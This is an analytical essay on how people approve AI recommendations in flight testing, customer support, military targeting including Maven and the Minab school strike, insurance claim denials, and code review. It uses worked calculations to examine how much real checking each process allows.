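Test pilots took a larger part in Have Remy, a project Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026. Students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School defined a scenario in which the agent had to evade a missile, helped shape its training in simulation and flew it through more than 100 test points. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed's engineers used the students' feedback to correct the code and had the new version in the aircraft within hours, but notes that the company's statement leaves unclear whether flights and retraining alternated repeatedly or happened in a single sequence. This makes it hard to judge how much the students' feedback improved the agent, and the claims of success come from the company that built it.

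The students in Have Remy also gave feedback on monitoring algorithms, a safeguard that an office override log lacks. These algorithms compare the agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. They can reveal a discrepancy even if the pilot felt nothing odd, so the engineers don't have to treat the pilot's silence as proof that a manoeuvre was correct.

Until recently, the tests left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, objected that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face contested environments and uncooperative opponents. In tests in April 2026, an agent did use live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts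 in eight flights. The target was a T-38 training jet, so the tests are weaker evidence of how the agent would perform against an opponent trying to escape.

According to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the X-62A is due to receive a radar, more computing capacity and modern data links. The work has also spread to ordinary fighters. In July 2026, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 in Florida with a pilot aboard who can take control by flipping a switch.

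### Learning from skilled customer-support agents

Companies can train a model on their best employees' work and give its advice to everyone else. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies this arrangement in technical customer support. A language model that had learned from skilled support workers' conversations suggested replies while a worker dealt with a customer. As is usual in augmented intelligence, the worker decided what to send.

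The study covered 5,172 agents. The company introduced the tool to agents at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in the work of those who had it with changes among those who did not have it yet. About 1,300 agents had access, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*, an article from the National Bureau of Economic Research. A staggered introduction provides weaker evidence than randomly choosing who gets the tool first, because the results could mislead if the company started with people who were about to improve anyway.

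With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better. The most experienced and most skilled agents became a little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In an earlier working paper on the same study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) reported an average gain of 14% and a gain of 34% for novices and low-skilled workers. They found minimal effect on the best agents, so the slight decline in quality appears only in the later version.

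The pattern makes sense if the model passes on what skilled agents already know, and the 2023 paper offers suggestive evidence that it does. Novices get advice that would otherwise take months to pick up, while experts get advice drawn partly from people like themselves and may sometimes accept a suggestion slightly worse than the reply they would have written. The published study also found evidence that agents learned from the assistant, so training ran in both directions.

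This creates a problem if the company retrains the model on its top performers' latest conversations, because some of the replies will be the model's own suggestions, which those performers accepted. The model then learns from its own output as if an expert had written it, and any small decline in the experts' work becomes part of the standard. The company could get examples free of the model's influence by turning off suggestions for some skilled agents' conversations, but those agents would lose whatever speed the tool would have given them.

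The number of issues resolved per hour also does not show how often agents noticed bad suggestions. A novice who accepts every suggestion may still improve a great deal if most of them are good. That improvement benefits the company and its customers, but it is weak evidence that the novice could correct the machine.

### Recording staff to train AI agents

An AI agent that will operate office software needs a different kind of example, one that shows how people click and type through a task. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would record these actions on their work computers. Its Model Capability Initiative logged keystrokes, mouse movements and menu choices and took occasional screenshots. Meta said its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, according to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*. It also promised to protect sensitive content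 and not to use the recordings in performance reviews.

Such a recording shows what a person did, but seldom why, or whether it was right. Suppose an insurer recorded doctors who signed refusals in 1.2 seconds without opening the file. An agent trained on those recordings would learn to do the same, unless someone first separated the good work from the bad. Reviewers also miss errors in a correction log, but the log keeps the model's outputs, so someone can re-check them.

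Meta's employees objected mainly on other grounds. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* reports that when they asked how to opt out, they learned they could not. More than 1,500 signed a petition raising concerns about privacy, data security, battery drain and the lack of control over when the software monitored them. One employee told the BBC that the plan felt "very dystopian", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*.

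Some also feared, with reason, that they were training their replacements. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had announced that agents would eventually do most of the work, and the company planned to cut a tenth of its workforce from 20 May. The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* also reports that legal experts thought the tracking would probably break European data-protection law.

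After weeks of protest, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption. In an internal memo, it said that it remained confident in its privacy protections but had heard the concerns. People will tend to pause during sensitive or unusual work, so the training data will include too little of it. This doesn't justify denying employees the choice, but whoever tests the agent should know which work is missing.

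Meta suspended the programme on 22 June 2026 after the collected data had become visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). A spokesperson said there was no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data, and that the pause would last while the company investigated. An employee who had opposed the programme called the problem a "mess that was inevitable" and said that managers had failed to acknowledge the risk (Geo News, 2026, *Meta suspends controversial worker monitoring program*). In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described the programme as suspended.

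## Approving machine recommendations in military targeting

A detector trained on labelled video marks an object with a yellow box on an analyst's screen. Several people have to agree before that leads to a strike, and each of them sees a different part of the evidence.

### One target through the Maven Smart System

Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher parked beside a warehouse. The example is invented, but the steps follow public descriptions of Maven. The video is one of many feeds. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version of Maven in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has since grown significantly. The analyst sees them on one map and can switch from video to radar or satellite images. Maven also adapts the screen to each user's role and security clearance, as Probasco describes, so two people looking at the same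 warehouse may not see the same information. Maven doesn't show either of them reports from systems that aren't connected to it.

The detector puts a box around the launcher and labels it. The analyst, who has the video on screen, can confirm, change or reject the label. People later in the process will probably have less direct evidence.

Next, the analyst matches the detection with other intelligence, such as intercepted radio signals or a document that names the unit at the warehouse. The analyst can reject a match or ask for another look at the site. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that people once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Language models can now help with the documents too, but someone who reads only a model's summary won't notice what it left out.

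If the match holds up, the launcher becomes a nomination, a proposal to strike that enters a digital queue for officers to consider. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas describes a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated this step. Stanley said the work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. An officer can put the nomination forward, change its priority or drop it, but by this stage is probably reviewing a record the analyst put together, with a label, a position and supporting images.

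Military lawyers advise on whether the strike is lawful, and the commander has a legal duty to keep civilian casualties as low as feasible. Specialists in civilian harm can map the surroundings, assess whether civilians are present and plan a less dangerous strike, perhaps with a smaller bomb or at a different hour. It is unclear how much of this Maven shows its users, because CSIS's summary of the public demonstrations goes straight from selecting a target to choosing a weapon. Sensitive targets go through a separate review, which the 18th Airborne Corps says it could complete within two hours, according to the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

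The commander then sees the launcher alongside a ranked list of ways to hit it. An algorithm compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The commander can choose a lower-ranked option, wait or refuse. But the ranking only concerns how to strike, so studying it doesn't help the commander judge whether the object is a launcher.

The order goes out from the same screen. If an aircraft carries it out, the pilot can make one more check. Mediaite's *Kirsten Gillibrand Grills U.S. Military Commander* reports that General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands US forces in Europe, told senators that as a fighter pilot he personally assessed the risk to civilians before every weapon release. A cruise missile has no pilot to make this check. After the strike, analysts watch the effects through the same sensors and store a damage assessment in Maven. They can record that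 the supposed launcher was a crane, but this can only prevent later mistakes.

Nothing in this sequence happens unless a person acts, so it counts as augmented intelligence under the do-nothing test. But the people with the most authority see the evidence least directly. The analyst sees the object, the officer sees the analyst's record, and the commander sees that record with a list of weapons attached.

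Fixed targets such as military bases go through a different process. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Central Command maintains a list of them that the US has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers check the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. The process starts from a database entry, and the last person to study the site closely may have done so years earlier.

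### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, the series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Probasco reports that the Corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the Iraq war that began in 2003. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

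Probasco's team interviewed members of the Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. This is good evidence of how people used the system, but not a controlled comparison in which both cells worked on the same targets. The passage that makes the comparison doesn't define "match", which could refer to the number of targets processed, the time each one took or the share that were correct.

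The hundredfold difference is in the number of staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the same study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, a much stronger claim than the comparison supports.

The two cells also worked in different conditions. Scarlet Dragon began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, with no civilians living nearby. The count of 20 covers the targeting cell, so it presumably excludes the people elsewhere who label images and maintain the software.

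Still, a large reduction in staff is plausible. If 2,000 people spent much of their time moving information between systems, connecting the systems would make many of them unnecessary. But people who copy a detection from one screen to another can also notice errors in it, and a smaller cell has fewer chances to do so. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If the same 20 people divided these decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

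### How much checking the numbers allow

The next two calculations are illustrations and do not describe any real unit. Twenty reviewers on a 12-hour shift have

$$20 \times 12 \times 60 = 14{,}400$$

minutes between them. With 1,000 nominations, they have 14.4 minutes for each. With 10,000, they have 1.4 minutes. This assumes that nobody takes a break and that only one person checks each nomination. If a rule requires two people to check every target, 14.4 minutes becomes 7.2.

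Difficult cases leave less time for the others. If 50 of the 1,000 nominations take two hours each, they use 6,000 minutes, which leaves just under nine minutes for each of the other 950.

An unnamed official quoted by CSIS said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If target nominations rose fiftyfold from 1,000 and the number of reviewers stayed at 20, the reviewers would have about 17 seconds for each nomination.

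Short checks would matter less if nearly every nomination were right, but real targets may be rare among the objects that a sensor picks up. Suppose there are 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. A detector finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore produces 90 true alarms and, from the other 9,900 objects, 495 false ones. The probability that a flagged object is a real target is

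$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%.$$

Now suppose the reviewers judge 90% of the flagged objects correctly, whether they are real targets or false alarms. They approve 81 real targets and about 50 false ones, so 38% of the targets they approve are wrong. An equally accurate second reviewer, judging independently, would cut that share to about 6% but would also reject eight more real targets. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved a target may not judge independently.

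The detector also missed ten targets. To find them, the reviewers would have to look through the 9,415 objects it didn't flag. Even if they spent the whole shift on this, they would have about a minute and a half for each object.

Published figures for Maven's accuracy are old and hard to use in such a calculation. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer models may do much better. A single percentage also doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms, and the reviewers' workload depends mostly on the false alarms.

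### Lavender and the twenty-second check

A major dispute over hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, the 20 reviewers in the first illustration could review 43,200 names in a shift. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that analysts used to cross-check intelligence.

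Kahn and colleagues consider the claim that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect". They cite later reporting by Dwoskin (2024) and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They make this brief judgement in a footnote, based on someone else's reporting, and offer no new evidence. Their paper does not address the wider controversy.

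The accounts may partly describe different things. A 20-second final check could follow hours of work by other analysts, or it could be the only human check. Records of which files reviewers opened and how many names they rejected would help establish which happened.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made the important decision when they set the threshold. In another invented example, a strict threshold produces a list of 1,000 people, 90% of them militants, and a looser one produces a list of 3,000, 70% of them militants. Loosening the threshold raises the number of people wrongly listed from 100 to 900. A commander who does this exercises human judgement, but without looking at any of the 800 additional people wrongly listed, so someone still has to check the people on the list one by one.

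### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the 2025 US bombing of Iran, said on the record that Central Command had built a system able to handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours and that his successor was using it against Iran.

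The evidence about Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less firm. Maven's language features have run on Anthropic's models, according to CSIS, but accounts of what Claude did in the war differ. Lyngaas's sources say that AI tools such as Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Albergotti describes Claude only as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference affects what a reviewer has to check, because a bad summary hides a fact about a target already under consideration, while a bad suggestion adds a target that people would not otherwise have considered.

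None of these accounts shows that the 1,000 targets Claude reportedly suggested were the same 1,000 that American forces hit, and many fixed sites had probably been on Central Command's list long before the war. If the targets were the same, the reviewers rejected almost nothing. The accounts also don't include the number of nominations that people turned down, which would show whether approval was more than a formality.

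Officials have responded by saying that a person makes the final decision. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators. In June, after the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine and fallen out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, an official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". Both statements, like Palantir's similar assurance, would be true even if people approved everything the software proposed.

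### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, was among the places hit on the first day. The school was on land that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a wall separated it from the base, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

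The physical evidence points strongly to an American missile. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, geolocated a video showing a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door the same day. Experts judged that photographed fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them.

The death toll is less certain. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Airwars (2026), which independently monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority children, and at least 95 wounded. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175 dead. Some of the confusion comes from the number 168, which is the number of children killed according to state media but the minimum total death toll according to Livingstone.

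The US military has not published its findings on the Iran school strike. In March an unnamed official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. Central Command received the findings in April, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026) shows that Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, was still asking for them in mid-October. Defence officials reportedly intended to wait until after the November elections to release them.

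A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made a similar argument about outdated intelligence in March. The duty to verify a target applies whether a person or a program proposed it.

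#### How the wrong label survived

Public information about the cause comes from journalists and their mostly unnamed sources, who agree that the military's records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former US officials, which NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises. According to these officials, intelligence analysts noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but they recorded the change in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification stayed in that database and was fed into Maven with other potential targets. Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day.

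NDTV relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Those images would date from about 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a commercial image from 2018 that already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The military's images may have been less detailed, or someone may have looked at the school without recognising it. Only the second would be a reviewer's mistake.

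The common complaint that people reviewing AI targeting have too little time only partly applies to the Minab school strike. The wrong entry had been in the database for years, so staff could have caught it long before the last 14 minutes. But the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the final preparations. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff used to take hours to prepare proposed target lists and did much of this work in minutes with Maven.

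Adding reviewers helps only if they can see different evidence. Suppose four people review a target and each has a 50% chance of spotting an error. If their judgements are independent, all four will miss it about 6% of the time. If they all rely on the same outdated entry and have nothing to compare it with, they will all miss it every time.

A specialist in civilian harm might have looked for other evidence, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the site before the strike, and the rules did not require such a review.

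#### Whether AI contributed

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that people were to blame. Analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Bloomberg's sources also described an old human error, but said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven. It remains unclear why these staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

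According to NDTV, Palantir told Bloomberg that others are responsible for the data in Maven and for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. If both accounts are accurate, Central Command staff were relying on a safeguard that Palantir says it never agreed to provide.

In July, CNN cited three sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. This differs from Bloomberg's account, but they could both be true if the alerts appeared in one system and the staff who trusted Maven were looking at another.

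The two accounts call for different remedies. If no warning reached the reviewers, someone has to build one and tell users about its limits. If people saw warnings and went ahead, a rule that blocks the strike until someone resolves the warning might have saved the school, but a better detector of old data would not have.

Gillibrand has also said there was "no reason to believe that targeting had AI involvement at all" in the war, but that she needed "to know that for a fact", according to *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, a report by the Iranian news agency ABNA24. If the first remark refers to the whole war, it is hard to reconcile with what Kurilla said about Central Command's system. It could still be true of the school, because the Pentagon has published no finding on whether AI played a part.

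These accounts all trace the error to records that people kept, and none attributes it to a detector mistaking a school for a barracks. They differ on what the software did with those records and what its users assumed it had done. The case is therefore good evidence that an approval process with many human stages can still pass on a mistake made years earlier, but it reveals little about how well AI recognises targets.

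After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. According to Zee News, a person familiar with the matter said the system had already identified some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has also tightened its procedures and uses AI more to verify intelligence. Software is well suited to comparing thousands of old entries with recent images, which is tedious work for people. However, reviewers may treat a target without a warning as one that somebody has checked.

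### The aborted interdiction

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate Minab and a second case. In the second, US Special Operations Command Pacific reportedly distributed intelligence containing a possible AI hallucination, a falsehood that a language model presents as fact. The military then called off an interdiction, an operation to stop something or someone in transit. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* notes that the senators gave no further operational details and that the material they released does not independently establish either failure.

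If the report is right, this kind of error may be harder to guard against than a false detection. An officer can easily tell that software drew a yellow box on a video, but a false sentence in an intelligence report can look like all the others, and the officer may not know that there is any machine output to check.

Somebody did stop the operation, which supports human oversight, but how strongly depends on how they found the problem. An analyst may have traced the claim back and found that it had no source, or the forces may have arrived and found nothing there.

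## Approving machine recommendations in companies

Every target nomination in Maven waits for a person, however briefly that person looks at it. A company with millions of small claims or refunds to settle seldom wants to pay for even a brief look at each one. The usual design is confidence routing. The model estimates how likely its answer is to be correct, the software carries out the answers that score above a cut-off, and a person decides the rest. By the do-nothing test, the system operates autonomously above the cut-off and is augmented intelligence below it. (Customer-support assistants that only suggest replies have no cut-off, since the worker sends every message.)

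### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose a retailer's model settles refund requests. A review costs *r* in staff time, a wrong decision costs *L*, and the reviewer is always right. If the model has probability *p* of being correct, leaving the case to the software costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while a review costs *r* whatever the value of *p*. The review is cheaper when

$$r < (1-p)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{r}{L}.$$

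With *r* = $5 and *L* = $200, the cut-off is 97.5%. At 99% confidence, the expected loss without review is $2, so a $5 review isn't worth it. At 90%, the expected loss is $20, so the review is worth its cost.

Real reviewers miss things. If a reviewer catches only a share *c* of the model's errors, the review saves *c*(1 − *p*)*L* instead of the whole expected loss, and the condition becomes

$$p < 1 - \frac{r}{cL}.$$

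The cut-off drops to 95% for a reviewer who catches half the errors, and to about 93% if the same reviewer also reverses 1% of the model's correct decisions, at a cost of $200 each. The worse the reviewers are, the fewer cases are worth sending to them. A reviewer who catches fewer than one error in forty is never worth the $5 cost of a review.

A company in that position can drop the reviews or pay for better ones. Suppose a $15 review catches 95% of errors, while the quick $5 review catches half. When the model is 80% sure, the review and the errors it misses cost an average of $17 per case with the $15 review and $25 with the $5 review. When the model is 90% sure, the $5 review is slightly cheaper, at $15 against $16.

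The cut-off also works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 98% of the time when it is 98% sure. Suppose the model is 98% sure in 10,000 cases but gets only 90% of them right. The company expects errors to cost $40,000, but they cost $200,000, while reviewing all 10,000 cases would have cost $50,000.

Good calibration on average can hide the same problem. If 9,000 of those cases are routine and the model gets 99.5% of them right, it can get 84.5% of the other 1,000 right and still average 98%. Each unusual case then carries an expected loss of $31, but its score looks like those of the routine cases. Reviewers won't discover this because the cases never reach them, so somebody has to check a random sample of what the software handled alone.

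### When the customer bears the loss

The formula has a single *L*, but a mistake can harm the customer much more than the company. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with a Cigna health plan, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second company doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, ProPublica reports.

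Cigna had refused the claim through PxDx, its system for matching procedures to diagnoses. In one internal document, the company estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal such a refusal. If every appeal succeeded, wrongly refusing a $350 claim would cost the company $17.50 on average, plus the cost of handling appeals.

Appeal rates vary. Ali Rogin of PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million refusals in 2021. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, patients in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. The table below applies the formula to these rates, keeping the invented cost of $5 per review and assuming that every appeal against a wrong refusal succeeds.

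| Share of wrong refusals the company ends up paying | Company's average loss on a $350 claim | Cut-off for human review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $350 | 98.6% |
| 12% | $42 | 88.1% |
| 5% | $17.50 | 71.4% |
| 0.2% | $0.70 | None, since a review never pays |

At a 5% appeal rate, an insurer that counted only its own losses would refuse a claim without review when the model gave a 75% probability that refusal was correct, even though one in four such refusals would be wrong.

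Real reviews can cost far more than $5. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, which a nurse and then a doctor check, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, said it was cheaper just to pay small claims. PxDx made refusing them cheap as well. Under the formula, the company should skip the review for claims this small, but the formula doesn't determine whether the company then pays or refuses, which is what the patient cares about.

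In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. Officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test, although the officials acknowledged in their presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience".

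Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so doctors still had to sign the PxDx refusals. The average review took 1.2 seconds, which would cost five cents if a doctor costs $150 an hour. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, about 40 hours' work at that speed. At four minutes each, the same claims would have taken about 8,000 hours. The review was almost useless as a safeguard because the doctors did not open the files.

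Cigna called the reporting biased and told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. But Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx cases, and he is credible on this point because he defends the system as a way to cut the cost of health care. Cigna also pointed out that the process starts after treatment, so it withholds payment, not care. That is fair, although a patient who expects a $350 bill may skip the next test. Its claim that PxDx speeds up approvals is harder to assess without knowing how many claims the system approves.

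### The Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had refused their treatment. Standing is an obstacle for anyone who wants to challenge an automated refusal. Van Terheyden knew nothing about PxDx when he received his bill, and a refusal letter signed by a doctor gives a patient little reason to suspect that software determined the outcome.

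The two sides have since gathered most of their evidence, including nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A parallel case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the California plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

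The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, naviHealth's algorithm for predicting rehabilitation stays. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The rest of the case depends on a promise in the company's own documents. UnitedHealth told its customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that it broke this promise by using AI, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth says the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions is a "faulty premise". The court may therefore have to determine whether doctors made the decisions themselves or approved the software's recommendations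 only as a formality.

The court order cites a Senate investigation that found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This suggests the algorithm may have contributed, but naviHealth was a company with its own staff and procedures, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the algorithm.

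Successful appeals don't isolate the effect of nH Predict either. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that about 95% of appealed refusals of skilled-nursing stays ended in approval, compared with 97% for requests naviHealth processed. Both figures are alarming, but they are close, so they may indicate a problem with how insurers refuse this kind of care, whether or not they use nH Predict.

The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth has tried to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits court challenges to rates filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the deadline passed more than a year ago.

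### Code review after a mandate to double output

Software companies have a similar bottleneck. A developer submits a code change as a pull request, and a colleague traditionally reads it before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

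In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. These figures cover the 564 developers with at least three active months. AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

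The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier volume, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically with AI review, making the process autonomous for those changes.

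People reviewed more pull requests in absolute terms after the mandate. For every 100 pull requests before it, there were about 310 afterward. Roughly 39 of the original 100 received a human comment, compared with 65 of the 310. But the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have taken them seriously. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those with an AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

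#### What steady merge and revert rates can show

The company's usual indicators of quality changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests.

A revert means somebody noticed a mistake and thought it worth undoing. The steady revert rate is therefore decent evidence against a rise in obvious failures, such as changes that crash a service the same afternoon. But the rate, like a log of operators' corrections, leaves out mistakes nobody notices, and human reviewers were seeing a smaller share of the code than before.

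The share of changes that staff revert can stay the same while many more faults go unnoticed. Suppose developers at a hypothetical company merge 1,000 changes a month, 2% are faulty, and staff notice and revert half of the faulty ones. Staff then revert 10 changes, or 1% of the total, and miss 10 faults. Later, developers merge 3,000 changes a month, 4% are faulty, and staff notice and revert only a quarter of the faulty ones. Staff now revert 30 changes, which is still 1%, but miss 90 faults.

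The merge rate is even less informative about review, because it depends on the reviewers' own decisions. A team that approved everything without reading it would have a merge rate near 100%.

Another, more encouraging explanation for the steady rates is that the automated reviewers catch what people used to catch. He and colleagues found no clear excess of bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes, though they call this check coarse. They had no data on outages or on whether the code had become harder to maintain. An independent second review of a random sample of merged changes would be a better test.

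#### Review in other organisations

The drop in review may depend on who submits a change as well as on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", people who run many coding agents, the review rate fell below 30%. It had been about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so some of these people already worked with little review.

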